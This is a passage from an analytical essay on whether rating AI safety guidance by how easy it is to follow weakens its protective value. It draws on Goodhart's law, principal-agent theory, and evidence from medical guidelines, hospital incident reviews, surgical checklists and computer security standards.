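- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the score. A developer that wants to avoid an audit could rate it as unworkable.

Their example of the last type is a story, which may not be true, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more cobras.

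In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and especially on how often that gap is extremely large. If a few documents are vastly easier to follow than they are protective, selecting hard enough for ease will favor them.

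However, their results describe what happens as optimisation continues towards a limit, and safety guidance faces much less pressure than that. A committee may revise a code only a handful of times, and a five-point rating cannot rise above five. To check for distortion, independent experts could rate how much protection successive drafts offer, without seeing the ease scores. If both ratings rose together, pursuing ease would not be distorting the guidance.

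### Effort moves to the graded task

Easy guidance could also increase risk by drawing effort away from something more useful. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. They discussed a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

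In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another, at a personal cost C. The employer benefits from both but can observe only t₁, with some random error. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured effort, and increases t₁ until one more unit would cost as much as the bonus. Nobody pays for t₂, so the worker does only as much of it as personal motivation supports. If the employer wants some of both, the best bonus is:

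α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of one more unit of each kind of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises the cost of the other. The variable r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort, so the numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, and it equals one if the measurement is exact.

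For an AI developer, the measured task might be writing documents for a grader, and the unmeasured task might be looking for ways a model could cause harm. Suppose that another unit of documents is worth 1, another unit of searching is worth 3, and each unit of documents reduces searching by half a unit. With exact measurement, the best bonus is 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, so any reward for documents would do harm. But if each unit of documents added half a unit of searching, perhaps because writing a test plan exposes gaps in it, the best bonus would be 2.5.

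Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best to offer no bonus when the unmeasured work is essential, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. The owner can measure delay but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to neglect both.

The argument assumes that the two tasks compete for the same people's attention, which is more likely at a small company. A large developer can hire policy staff to write documents while other teams test and secure its models. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Even then, the teams may compete for money and executives' time. The argument also assumes that a good grade is valuable enough to change what a company does, but a grade from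 an outside group is usually a weaker incentive than a wage.

A developer's records could show whether paperwork takes effort away from searching for dangers. If the staff time and computing power spent on that search stayed the same or rose after a new rubric increased the paperwork, there would be no sign of such a shift.

### The raters' own interests

Developers who rate guidance are judging measures they would have to pay for, while most of the harm from skipping those measures might fall on others. Suppose an audit costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the company would have borne $5 million. The audit is worth a net $90 million to society, but the company loses $5 million by having it. Its staff can be honest about feasibility and still notice every obstacle, because they have little reason to look for ways around them.

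An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, described the situation as "privatized profits but socialized harms". *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies a similar criticism to AI safety frameworks, in which the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. The paper argues that the company whose conduct is in question decides which risks are tolerable, when society should.

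Developers do bear some of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that a company that releases a risky model could lose its reputation and its users' trust, which might outweigh the short-term pressure to cut corners. It also says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking, so the case that developers underinvest in safety rests mostly on economic theory and evidence from other fields. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages they might owe. It attributes underinvestment more to rivals sharing the benefits of safety research and to the possibility that one company's disaster would ruin the whole industry's reputation.

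A large enough catastrophe would hurt the developers too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes in its model of the race to develop human-level AI that the damage falls equally on every player. That weakens the claim that raters escape the harm, but it doesn't make their interests the same as the public's. A company that counts only its own losses still ignores the public's, and its restraint cannot protect it from a reckless competitor. The expert in the 2026 study likewise said that the employees of AI companies are all threatened by what the other companies do.

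Ratings also depend on who fills in the form. A company's safety researchers may want an outside audit because it would help them in disputes with the product team, and they could rate it as more feasible than their managers would. None of the published graders collects ratings of this kind, so developers would advance their interests mainly by commenting on drafts, as regulated firms have done in other industries.

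Changes in liability law could test whether self-interest influences developers' ratings. In the model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies spend more on checking their AI systems as their liability for failures increases, and almost nothing as it approaches zero. If self-interest does influence ratings, developers should rate expensive checks as more workable after their liability rises, even though the technology is the same. If their ratings didn't change, and matched those of engineers with no stake in the outcome, this explanation would probably be wrong.

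### Risks without a known method

Guidance that has to be easy to act on may leave out dangers that nobody knows how to manage. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) shows how this can happen. It proposed additions to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, and concentrated on small, simple pieces of guidance that seemed "immediately tractable". Each piece had to meet several criteria, such as fitting companies' existing risk management systems and not imposing unreasonable costs or limiting beneficial innovation. If the drafters could not yet meet every criterion for an issue, they recommended that NIST put the issue on a roadmap for later versions.

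This was a sensible way to get something published, and a roadmap at least records what is missing. But a company can follow every instruction in such a guide without doing anything about the issues on the roadmap. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed guide for developers, included AI agents and methods for interpreting how large models work on its roadmap. Multiplying adoption by effect has the same flaw, because a safeguard that nobody can build yet has an adoption rate of zero and so scores zero, however valuable the research to invent it might be.

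Drafters can cover a danger without knowing how to fix it. As one of their high-priority steps, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to track important risks, even those they cannot yet measure. They also quote NIST's advice to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until the developer can manage them. A company can follow that advice without having a solution, although stopping may be very expensive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) instead lists the unsolved problems alongside current practice for each part of the risk management process.

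The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides some evidence that companies don't choose which risks to address by whether methods for handling them are known. If they did, poorly understood risks should be slow to appear in their frameworks, but several developers added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, on misalignment (when a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend) and on models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Only a minority of frameworks cover child sexual exploitation, although technology companies have had tools for detecting abusive images for years. Companies may have left it out because they reserve their frameworks for catastrophes, but that would also be a reason other than ease.

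A new section doesn't necessarily contain a demanding commitment, though. "We will monitor research on misalignment", for example, is easy to write and fulfil. A framework that holds back a model because no adequate test exists would be stronger evidence against this form of bias.

### Existing practice as the ceiling

The simplest way to show that a measure is feasible is to point to a company that already does it. Drafters who rely on this will recommend what the industry does now, which gives the best companies nothing new to do. An even safer choice for drafters is the least demanding common practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some frameworks list deleting a model's weights as a possible response to danger, while others go only as far as pausing development. Drafters looking for something that every developer already accepts would choose the pause.

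Grading by ease could also discourage companies from being the first to try an expensive safeguard. A developer that tries one shows that it is possible, and a regulator may then require it permanently. But a company that has already paid for a safeguard may want its rivals to have to pay for it too.

Copying the best existing practice can still prevent a lot of harm when most companies are far behind it, as they are in SaferAI's scores. Copying is more limited for risk analysis, where even the best published commitments score poorly.

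Graders can take their criteria from outside the companies they grade, as SaferAI did by drawing on other industries. Stelling and colleagues also keep their scoring method fixed over time, so if the industry's practices declined, the scores would fall while the standard stayed the same. Graders can use the rubric to find a gap that no AI developer has filled, but not to determine whether filling it is feasible.

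Researchers could use past guidance to test whether existing practice limits what guidance achieves. They would look for measures that no AI developer used when guidance first recommended them, and count how many developers had adopted them a few years later. If developers often adopted such measures, drafters who waited for a company to go first were too cautious.

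## Is guidance that people find easy followed more, and does it protect more?

How much a grader loses by selecting for ease depends on how much more often people follow easy guidance and whether it protects them less. Researchers have measured one or both of these for guidance to family doctors, home computer users, hospitals and makers of internet-connected devices. None of these groups closely resembles AI developers, but the studies cover guidance that people actually received, and several measured ease, adoption or effect separately.

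### Vague and clear recommendations to doctors

Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, compared the decisions of 61 Dutch family doctors with their national guidelines. The team chose 47 recommendations on common problems such as sore throats, sprained ankles and high blood pressure. Four of the researchers independently judged whether each recommendation was, for example, vague or controversial. For three months the doctors filled in a form after every relevant consultation, recording 12,880 decisions in total.

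The doctors followed the recommendations in 61% of decisions overall, but the rate varied a good deal with the kind of recommendation.

| Attribute of the recommendation | Compliance if present | Compliance if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and not specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Requires a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Rests on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

Doctors followed vague recommendations about half as often as clear ones, which supports the view that unclear guidance does little good even when the advice is sound. But controversy made just as large a difference, and better wording cannot do much about a recommendation that doctors disagree with. Even when recommendations were clear, doctors did not follow them in a third of decisions.

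The last row of the table is reassuring. Doctors were more likely to follow recommendations backed by research, so in this case the guidance that was followed more was probably also more effective.

The study by Grol and colleagues was observational, and they draw no conclusions about cause. Vagueness, controversy and changes of routine together explained only 17% of the variation in compliance. The researchers also suspect that some recommendations described what doctors were already prepared to do. Such a recommendation has excellent compliance but changes nothing, so a grader who wants to reward adoption should count only the people who would not have acted without it. The study also recorded doctors' decisions but did not track their patients' health.

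An experiment gives better evidence that clarity itself makes a difference. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how Shekelle and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with either specific or non-specific guidelines. Clinicians with specific guidelines ordered more tests for the patients who needed them and fewer for those who didn't, so clarity improved the accuracy of their decisions as well as their willingness to act. The method is similar to the one Diver proposed for testing rules.

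Clear guidance doesn't have to be short. In *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?*, therapists were more willing to follow recommendations that explained what to do, for whom and why than ones that covered only what to do. It also cites a randomised trial with 84 mental health patients, in which a more readable version of a schizophrenia guideline improved their attitude to it and their intention to use it. Willingness and intention are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the results are consistent.

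### Security advice for home users

The Dutch researchers judged the recommendations themselves and did not ask the doctors how easy they were to follow. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) asked the people who would have to follow the advice how easy it was, and asked a separate group about its effect. They extracted 374 different pieces of advice, such as "use a password manager" and "turn off Bluetooth", from 1,264 web documents about online security.

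The team recruited 1,586 members of the US public to rate the advice and the readability of the documents. Three people rated how confident they were that they could follow each piece of advice, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be, each on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very". The team called the result perceived actionability. Three professional security experts, from a group of 41, also judged whether following each piece would improve a typical user's security, make no difference or do harm, and estimated the change in risk.

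Readability and actionability differed. Documents about storing data were fairly easy to read, but users found the advice hard to carry out. Documents about antivirus software were harder to read, though their advice was not especially difficult. A single score for clarity and feasibility would hide this difference.

All four scales correlated with whether people reported following the advice, and more people again reported following easier advice. However, the study relied on self-reports, and people who already use a password manager probably find the idea less daunting. Reported adoption also correlated strongly with how much priority people gave the advice, so ease was not the only factor.

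Users found most of the security advice fairly actionable, but Redmiles and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people consistently follow only a small part of it. They think the main problem is volume. The US government alone offers 205 different pieces of advice, and people have limited time and patience for security. A grader who scores instructions one at a time would miss this problem, because 200 instructions can each be easy and still be too many to follow.

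### What a filter for ease would delete

The study lists the 49 pieces of advice that users found hardest. Each got the worst possible median rating on at least one of the four scales. An editor who wanted to make the advice more actionable might delete all 49. The table compares the experts' majority verdicts on those items with their verdicts on the rest.

| Experts' verdict | 49 hardest items | Other 325 items |
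|---|---|---|
| Useful | 41 (84%) | 292 (90%) |
| Useless | 6 (12%) | 20 (6%) |
| Harmful | 1 (2%) | 6 (2%) |
| No agreement | 1 (2%) | 7 (2%) |

The editor would lose 41 useful items to remove six useless ones and one that the experts considered harmful. Another 20 useless items would remain, and the share of useful advice would rise only from 89% to 90%.

Some of the lost advice was among the best available. The experts thought ten of the 49 items would each cut a user's risk by 50%, at or near the top of their scale. These included using unique passwords, using a password manager and keeping separate computers for work and home. The experts also ranked using unique passwords as a top priority, along with only two other measures. The useless items included using an unbranded smartphone and changing your username regularly.

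Six of the ten most protective items failed on just one scale. An editor who deleted only the advice that failed on all four scales would remove five items, three of them useful. That is a much smaller loss, but it also keeps almost all of the useless advice.

Hard advice was, if anything, slightly more likely to be useless, so these figures don't show that easy advice protects less. If we score ease and usefulness as yes or no, their correlation is about 0.07. By the selection formula, filtering for ease would then be barely better than chance at finding protective advice. The websites already gave hard advice less often than easier advice, since the 49 hardest items were 13% of the distinct pieces of advice but less than 4% of all the advice given.

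### How far to trust the experts

The experts' ratings are opinions about risk, and some were probably wrong. All three experts who assessed the advice to change a password only if it has been compromised called it harmful and estimated that it increases risk by 30%, although NIST had already adopted that advice. Experts also estimated that "use encryption" reduces risk by 50% and "encrypt your hard drive" by 5%, a difference that is hard to explain unless different people rated them.

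The experts also struggled to set priorities, together naming 118 pieces of advice as belonging in a user's top five. Redmiles and colleagues suggest that experts rarely find out when a piece of advice has failed, so they assume that nearly everything helps a bit. Errors like these usually weaken a correlation, so the true relation between ease and effect could be stronger than the measured 0.07.

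Users' priorities had little or no correlation with experts', so a grader can't rely on users to pick out the advice that experts consider most important. Redmiles and colleagues prefer to measure how often people who follow a practice suffer a security breach. They want advisers to use these measurements to find the smallest and easiest set of steps that gives the most protection, so they see ease as a reason for choosing among effective measures.

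### The action hierarchy

Hospitals have a way of ranking safety measures that doesn't consider ease. After a patient is seriously harmed, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team works out why and proposes corrective actions. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) includes an action hierarchy, based on one from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, that sorts these actions into stronger, intermediate and weaker. An action is stronger if it depends less on people remembering to do the right thing.

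In one of the toolkit's examples, a patient slid off a chair in the shower and hit his face. The weaker response is to retrain the nurses on showering patients. An intermediate one is to identify patients who are likely to fall and give them extra help. The stronger response is to use a chair with straps to stop people from sliding. In general, training, warnings and new policies count as weak, checklists and software alerts as intermediate, and redesigned equipment and simpler procedures as strong.

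Strong actions can be easy. Removing an unnecessary step from a procedure counts as strong, and it saves staff time. But many actions, such as holding a training session, are both easy and weak because a hospital can do them without changing anything about the ward.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement advises hospital teams to find at least one strong or intermediate action for each cause, because weak actions are unlikely to be enough on their own. It doesn't advise against weak actions, which are often necessary to show staff what to do.

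### What hospitals propose

*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) used the hierarchy to rate the recommendations in two years of serious incident reports from Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes. The 214 reports contained 760 recommendations, of which 82% were weak and only 2% (18) were strong. Training and education alone accounted for 61%.

Proposals to study the problem further were the second-largest group, at 14%. These count as weak, although a study could lead to something stronger. Without them, the weak share would be 80% and the strong share 3%.

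Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, found a milder pattern in 300 Australian investigations, with 43% of ratings weak, 51% intermediate and 6% strong. Part of the difference comes from how researchers apply the scale. The Australian team counted reviews of existing policies as intermediate, whereas the American toolkit lists updating a policy as an example of a weak action. Counting those reviews as weak would raise the weak share to 62% and leave the strong share at 6%.

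*Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* (2024) reports on 148 corrective actions that followed 67 events at an American teaching hospital. The table also includes 39 recommendations from England's national patient safety investigators, which Peerally, Sutton and colleagues rated on the same scale in *From safety science to operational reality* (2026).

| Setting | Number of ratings | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
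|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong public hospitals, 2016–2018 | 760 | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| One US teaching hospital, 2020–2021 | 148 | 57% | 24% | 10% |
| Australian health services, 2022–2023 | 1,314 | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| England's national investigators, 2021–2022 | 39 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The researchers could not rate the remaining 9% of actions at the US hospital. The share of weak actions varies widely between the four settings, but the share of strong ones never exceeds 10%. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* cites a review with a similar result, in which less than 7% of 4,579 recommendations were strong.

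Counting recommendations may exaggerate the problem. A team that buys chairs with straps might also announce a new policy and train nurses to use the chairs, pairing one strong action with two weak ones. In Australia, a fifth of the investigations included at least one strong recommendation. Some causes may also have no strong remedy. None of these studies compared the proposals with the strong actions available, so we don't know how many the hospitals passed over.

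### What hospitals complete

By 2023, staff at the US hospital had completed 97.6% of the weak actions, 80.6% of the intermediate ones and 73.3% of the strong ones. Stronger actions were therefore harder to complete, as critics of grading by ease would expect.

But this gap accounts for little of the shortage of strong actions; most of the shortage was already present in what the hospital proposed. Excluding the 13 unrated actions, strong ones made up 11% of those proposed and 9% of those completed. Staff would have finished about four more strong actions if they had completed them as reliably as the weak ones, and 22 more if the hospital had proposed three times as many and they had still completed only 73%.

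Multiplying adoption by effect also favours the strong actions in this case. A strong action would make up for its lower completion rate if it removed at least a third more risk than a weak one. The hierarchy doesn't show how much more risk strong actions remove, but a third would be a small difference for an action that ranks two levels higher.

Staff completed 11 of only 15 strong actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is wide, from about 45% to 92%. At the lower end, a strong action would have to remove a little over twice as much risk as a weak one to give the same expected protection. The hospital may also have proposed only the strong actions it expected to finish, in which case proposing more would lower the rate. Other hospitals may do worse. The vast majority of the health staff surveyed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* did not agree that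 recommendations are reliably implemented.

### Why strong actions are rare

Kwok and colleagues give several reasons why hospital panels avoid strong recommendations, and some concern ease. Strong actions cost more and need more supervision. All of Hong Kong's public hospitals share one electronic records system, so a panel that finds a fault in it has to go through several committees and a series of technical tests, which usually takes months or years. In the meantime, colleagues may question the panel's competence. A panel can avoid these problems by recommending training instead.

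Several of the incidents had almost the same cause. Staff had typed patients' allergies into a free-text box, where the software could not check them against new prescriptions. Some panels recommended entering allergies in a format the software could check. Others settled for a weaker remedy, either training staff or reminding them to look at the allergy history.

However, some panels may have proposed weak actions because they overlooked faults in the system, not because they chose an easy remedy over a strong one. Kwok and colleagues note that the last central training course for investigators took place in 2009, and that some reports identified only mistakes by staff.

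That explanation fits the English investigators less well. They work for an independent national body and specialise in finding faults in systems, yet none of the 39 recommendations was strong. In focus groups with Peerally and colleagues, they described consulting the organisations that would have to act. One said, "We've had to soften", explaining that those organisations had called a proposal unachievable. Another said that the right action was sometimes impossible for lack of money or political will.

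This is fairly direct evidence that recipients' views on feasibility can weaken guidance. But it depends on what 12 investigators remembered, and Peerally and colleagues did not compare early drafts with final versions. The recipients may also have been right that some of the proposals were not feasible. The recommendations went to national bodies, which work mainly through policies and training but could in principle prompt stronger action in local hospitals.

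The softened recommendations were still unclear. Many were requests to "consider" or "review" something, and few specified who was responsible or what resources the work would need. The recipients complained about this and wanted costs and a business case. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* describes a similar combination, in which most proposals were weak, vague or without any specific action. Such recommendations would have lost marks for clarity but probably gained marks for how achievable the recipients found them. If a rubric adds the two scores together, one could cancel out the other.

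### Whether the same accidents happen again

A hospital's accident record is a rough check on whether its corrective actions work. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covers 302 analyses from a large teaching hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008. Teams proposed solutions in 106 of them. The most common solutions were training (20%), process changes (just under 20%) and reminders of existing policy (15%).

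Over those eight years, surgical teams repeatedly left sponges and other objects inside patients, even though the hospital analysed every case. After one incident, the review team decided that the policy on counting sponges was "effective as written" and that human error was a factor. It proposed re-emphasising the policy at two staff meetings.

Kellogg and colleagues think the accidents recurred because of the kinds of solutions the teams proposed. That is plausible, but the hospital carried out 35,000 operations a year, and a few such accidents might have happened under any policy. Without a comparable hospital that took stronger action, we can't tell how many were preventable. Kellogg and colleagues also note that no trial had tested whether root cause analysis or the solutions it produces work.

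The hierarchy is therefore a reasonable prediction of what will work, drawn largely from engineering and other industries, and not a measurement of harm. The conflict between ease and strength is also partly built into it, because actions rank higher if they don't rely on people's behaviour, which often means that someone has to buy or rebuild something. The lower completion rate for strong actions shows that such changes are harder to finish, but it doesn't prove that the most protective actions are always the hardest.

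The pattern isn't fixed, either, since one hospital group began grading its actions by strength and then produced strong ones more often.

### Advice to the makers of connected devices

Unlike family doctors and home users, AI developers can build safeguards into their products. Manufacturers of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and door locks, are more like AI developers in this respect. *Security Best Practices* (van Oorschot, 2022) analysed 1,013 pieces of security advice for these devices from industry, governments and universities. By the study's definition, 68% were not practices that anyone could act on. One common fault was confusing a desired outcome with the steps needed to reach it.

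Of the advice that qualified, 73% was about the software development phase, so most of it was for manufacturers and developers. So they have good reason to complain about unclear guidance, as AI developers do when a framework or code refers only to "acceptable" risk.

The researchers, not the manufacturers, decided which advice was actionable. This keeps companies from rating measures they would have to pay for, but it depends on the researchers applying the definition consistently. *A Close Look at a Systematic Method* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) examined that consistency by comparing how two people classified the same 1,013 items. Anyone who scores AI guidance for actionability could run the same check.

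Actionable advice could still be useless, and *Unleashing IoT Security* (2023) describes a way to check. The researchers turned a large collection of best practices into tests and applied them to nine real devices. They then used 18 vulnerabilities to estimate how much potential harm each practice would have prevented, and ranked the practices by that estimate. Nine devices are too few for a firm ranking, and the researchers call theirs indicative. But it is based on faults in actual products, so it is better grounded than a ranking based on how useful the practices sound to experts.

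Researchers could combine such a ranking with manufacturers' ratings of the same practices to find out whether ease and effect are related. AI developers could try this with the security flaws and successful attacks that testers have found in their models. The ranking would be of little use for judging safeguards against failures that nobody has yet observed, because there would be no recorded cases to test them on.

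## Do compliance checklists reduce harm or only show compliance?

A checklist is about as actionable as guidance gets, because each item names one step for the user to do and tick off. The action hierarchy still ranks checklists as intermediate, which suggests that being clear and easy to follow is not enough to make guidance protective.

Thousands of hospitals use a surgical checklist based on guidelines the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause the team confirms details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the part of the body to operate on, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether the sponge count is complete.

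### Eight hospitals and a whole province

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to a district hospital in Tanzania. A trained data collector at each hospital followed patients before and after the checklist was introduced. Deaths fell by almost half, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

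Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, treated this as a natural experiment and compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with three months after.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
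|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, no control group |
| Operations | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Compliance | Staff took all six of the safety steps measured for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and at least 98% from then on |

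Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but the small falls in deaths and complications could both be due to chance.

### Why Ontario's results were so different

The Ontario study was large enough to detect a benefit like the one in the eight hospitals, but it could have missed a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the measured difference was real, the checklist prevented about 60 deaths in those three months, which would justify the few minutes of talking it requires. The eight-hospital result is based on roughly 90 deaths, so chance may have exaggerated it. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish their results.

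Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of dying to begin with. About 61% went home the same day, and a fifth of the operations were on eyes. Low starting risk can explain why few lives were saved, but it doesn't easily explain why the proportional drop in deaths was small. Deaths after emergency surgery, where the risk was much higher, fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, about the same proportional drop as for all patients. At the four hospitals in rich countries in the eight-hospital study, deaths fell by a third, from 0.9% to 0.6%, although that difference could also be due to chance.

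Staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the steps. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, and typically a nurse decided whether the team had completed the checklist. In an editorial, Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted the figures, as The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports. He had good reason to, because even in the eight hospitals, where researchers were collecting data, staff missed at least one of the six measured steps for 43% of patients after adopting the checklist. After one Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, its staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations.

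In that Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall when it was incomplete. Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of this difference comes from which patients got a full checklist, rather than from completing every step. For example, a team might skip items in a rushed emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway. The Ontario study relied on administrative records, so it can't show how often teams there carried out the steps.

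Training is another possible explanation. Haynes and colleagues told each hospital where its care was weak, visited every site, and had local teams teach the staff. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational programme, so the quality of the training may explain the difference.

Training does not guarantee a benefit either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that combined the checklist with team training and coaching. Among its 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but the death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after.

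Finally, people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not an observer was in the operating room. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the staff knew about the project either way.

### Evidence from Scotland and Ethiopia

Some people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. They cited earlier studies in which deaths and complications had fallen. But most of the evidence on both sides compares hospitals with their own past, and surgery tends to get safer over time.

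*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) that compared surgical patients with patients who did not have surgery, using admissions to all of Scotland's acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014. The introduction of the checklist was associated with a 37% relative reduction in deaths among surgical patients. Their death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general rise in the quality of hospital care is an unlikely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may have contributed to the reduction.

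A survey of health facilities in Ethiopia also supports the checklist, though its design is weaker. Based on the counts in *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, 17% of the facilities that used the checklist reported a death around the time of surgery, compared with 43% of those that did not. Only 30 facilities did not use the checklist, and those that did may have been better run in other ways.

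Together, these studies suggest that the checklist saves lives in some hospitals, but probably fewer lives than the first results implied. The Ontario study shows that reported compliance near 100% is poor evidence of a large benefit.

### Following security standards to the letter

The Ontario debate is partly about whether staff followed the checklist. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) assumed perfect compliance and asked what could still go wrong. They studied three American computer security standards, which cover federal tax records, credit card payments and the electric grid. The standards may not have been intended as checklists, but all four compliance experts who worked with the team had seen auditors use them line by line.

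At least three researchers read each standard independently and recorded every instruction that could leave an organisation insecure if it did exactly what the text said. They discarded any problem they could not all agree on. They then rated how likely each remaining problem was to occur and how much damage it would do, and combined the two ratings into a risk level.

| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
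|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Card payments (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

About two thirds of the problems (100 of 148) came from instructions that were ambiguous or left out necessary details. The tax standard, for instance, requires a review after any "significant change" but doesn't define the term or assign the review to anyone. The card standard sets no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in tests. Clearer drafting would help with these problems, so a grader who rewarded clarity would often reward better security.

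Another 45 problems could expose data even if everyone understood the instructions. The tax standard lets technicians restore a system from a backup without checking whether an attacker has already infected it. It also requires users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the standard made organisations choose worse password security than they might have chosen without it. The password rule is easy to follow and audit, so a grader who looked only at actionability would have no reason to mark it down.

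The last three problems were rules that nobody could enforce, such as requiring guards and badge checks for people who work at home.

The four experts assessed 49 of the 148 problems, including nearly all of the most serious ones. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. They confirmed 35 of the 40 problems they assessed in the standards for tax records and card payments, but the electric grid expert confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other documents in the same set of standards cover some of the gaps. The experts on tax and grid security also thought the problems were less likely to cause trouble than the researchers did.

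### What the standards' owners did

The card industry's council responded best. It had already accepted one recommendation for the next version of its standard, to extend the rules from the part of a company's network that holds card data to the whole network. It was also considering the team's comments on ambiguous wording. A co-author of the grid standard promised to raise the findings at future meetings, but the next revision was years away.

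The researchers tried to contact the tax agency nine times over three months and received only automated replies. Almost half the problems in the agency's standard were in a section copied from old NIST guidance, which NIST had since updated twice. Two organisations that keep public lists of software flaws said compliance documents were outside their remit. A flaw in a standard can affect every organisation that follows it, but the researchers found no clear channel for reporting one.

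Stevens and colleagues counted the security problems that remain when organisations comply with the standards, but didn't count the problems that compliance prevents. They also didn't compare organisations that follow the standards with similar ones that don't, so their results can't show whether the standards reduce security breaches overall. The retailer Target passed an audit against the card standard in September 2013 and suffered a huge data breach that November, but one case can't show the overall effect either.

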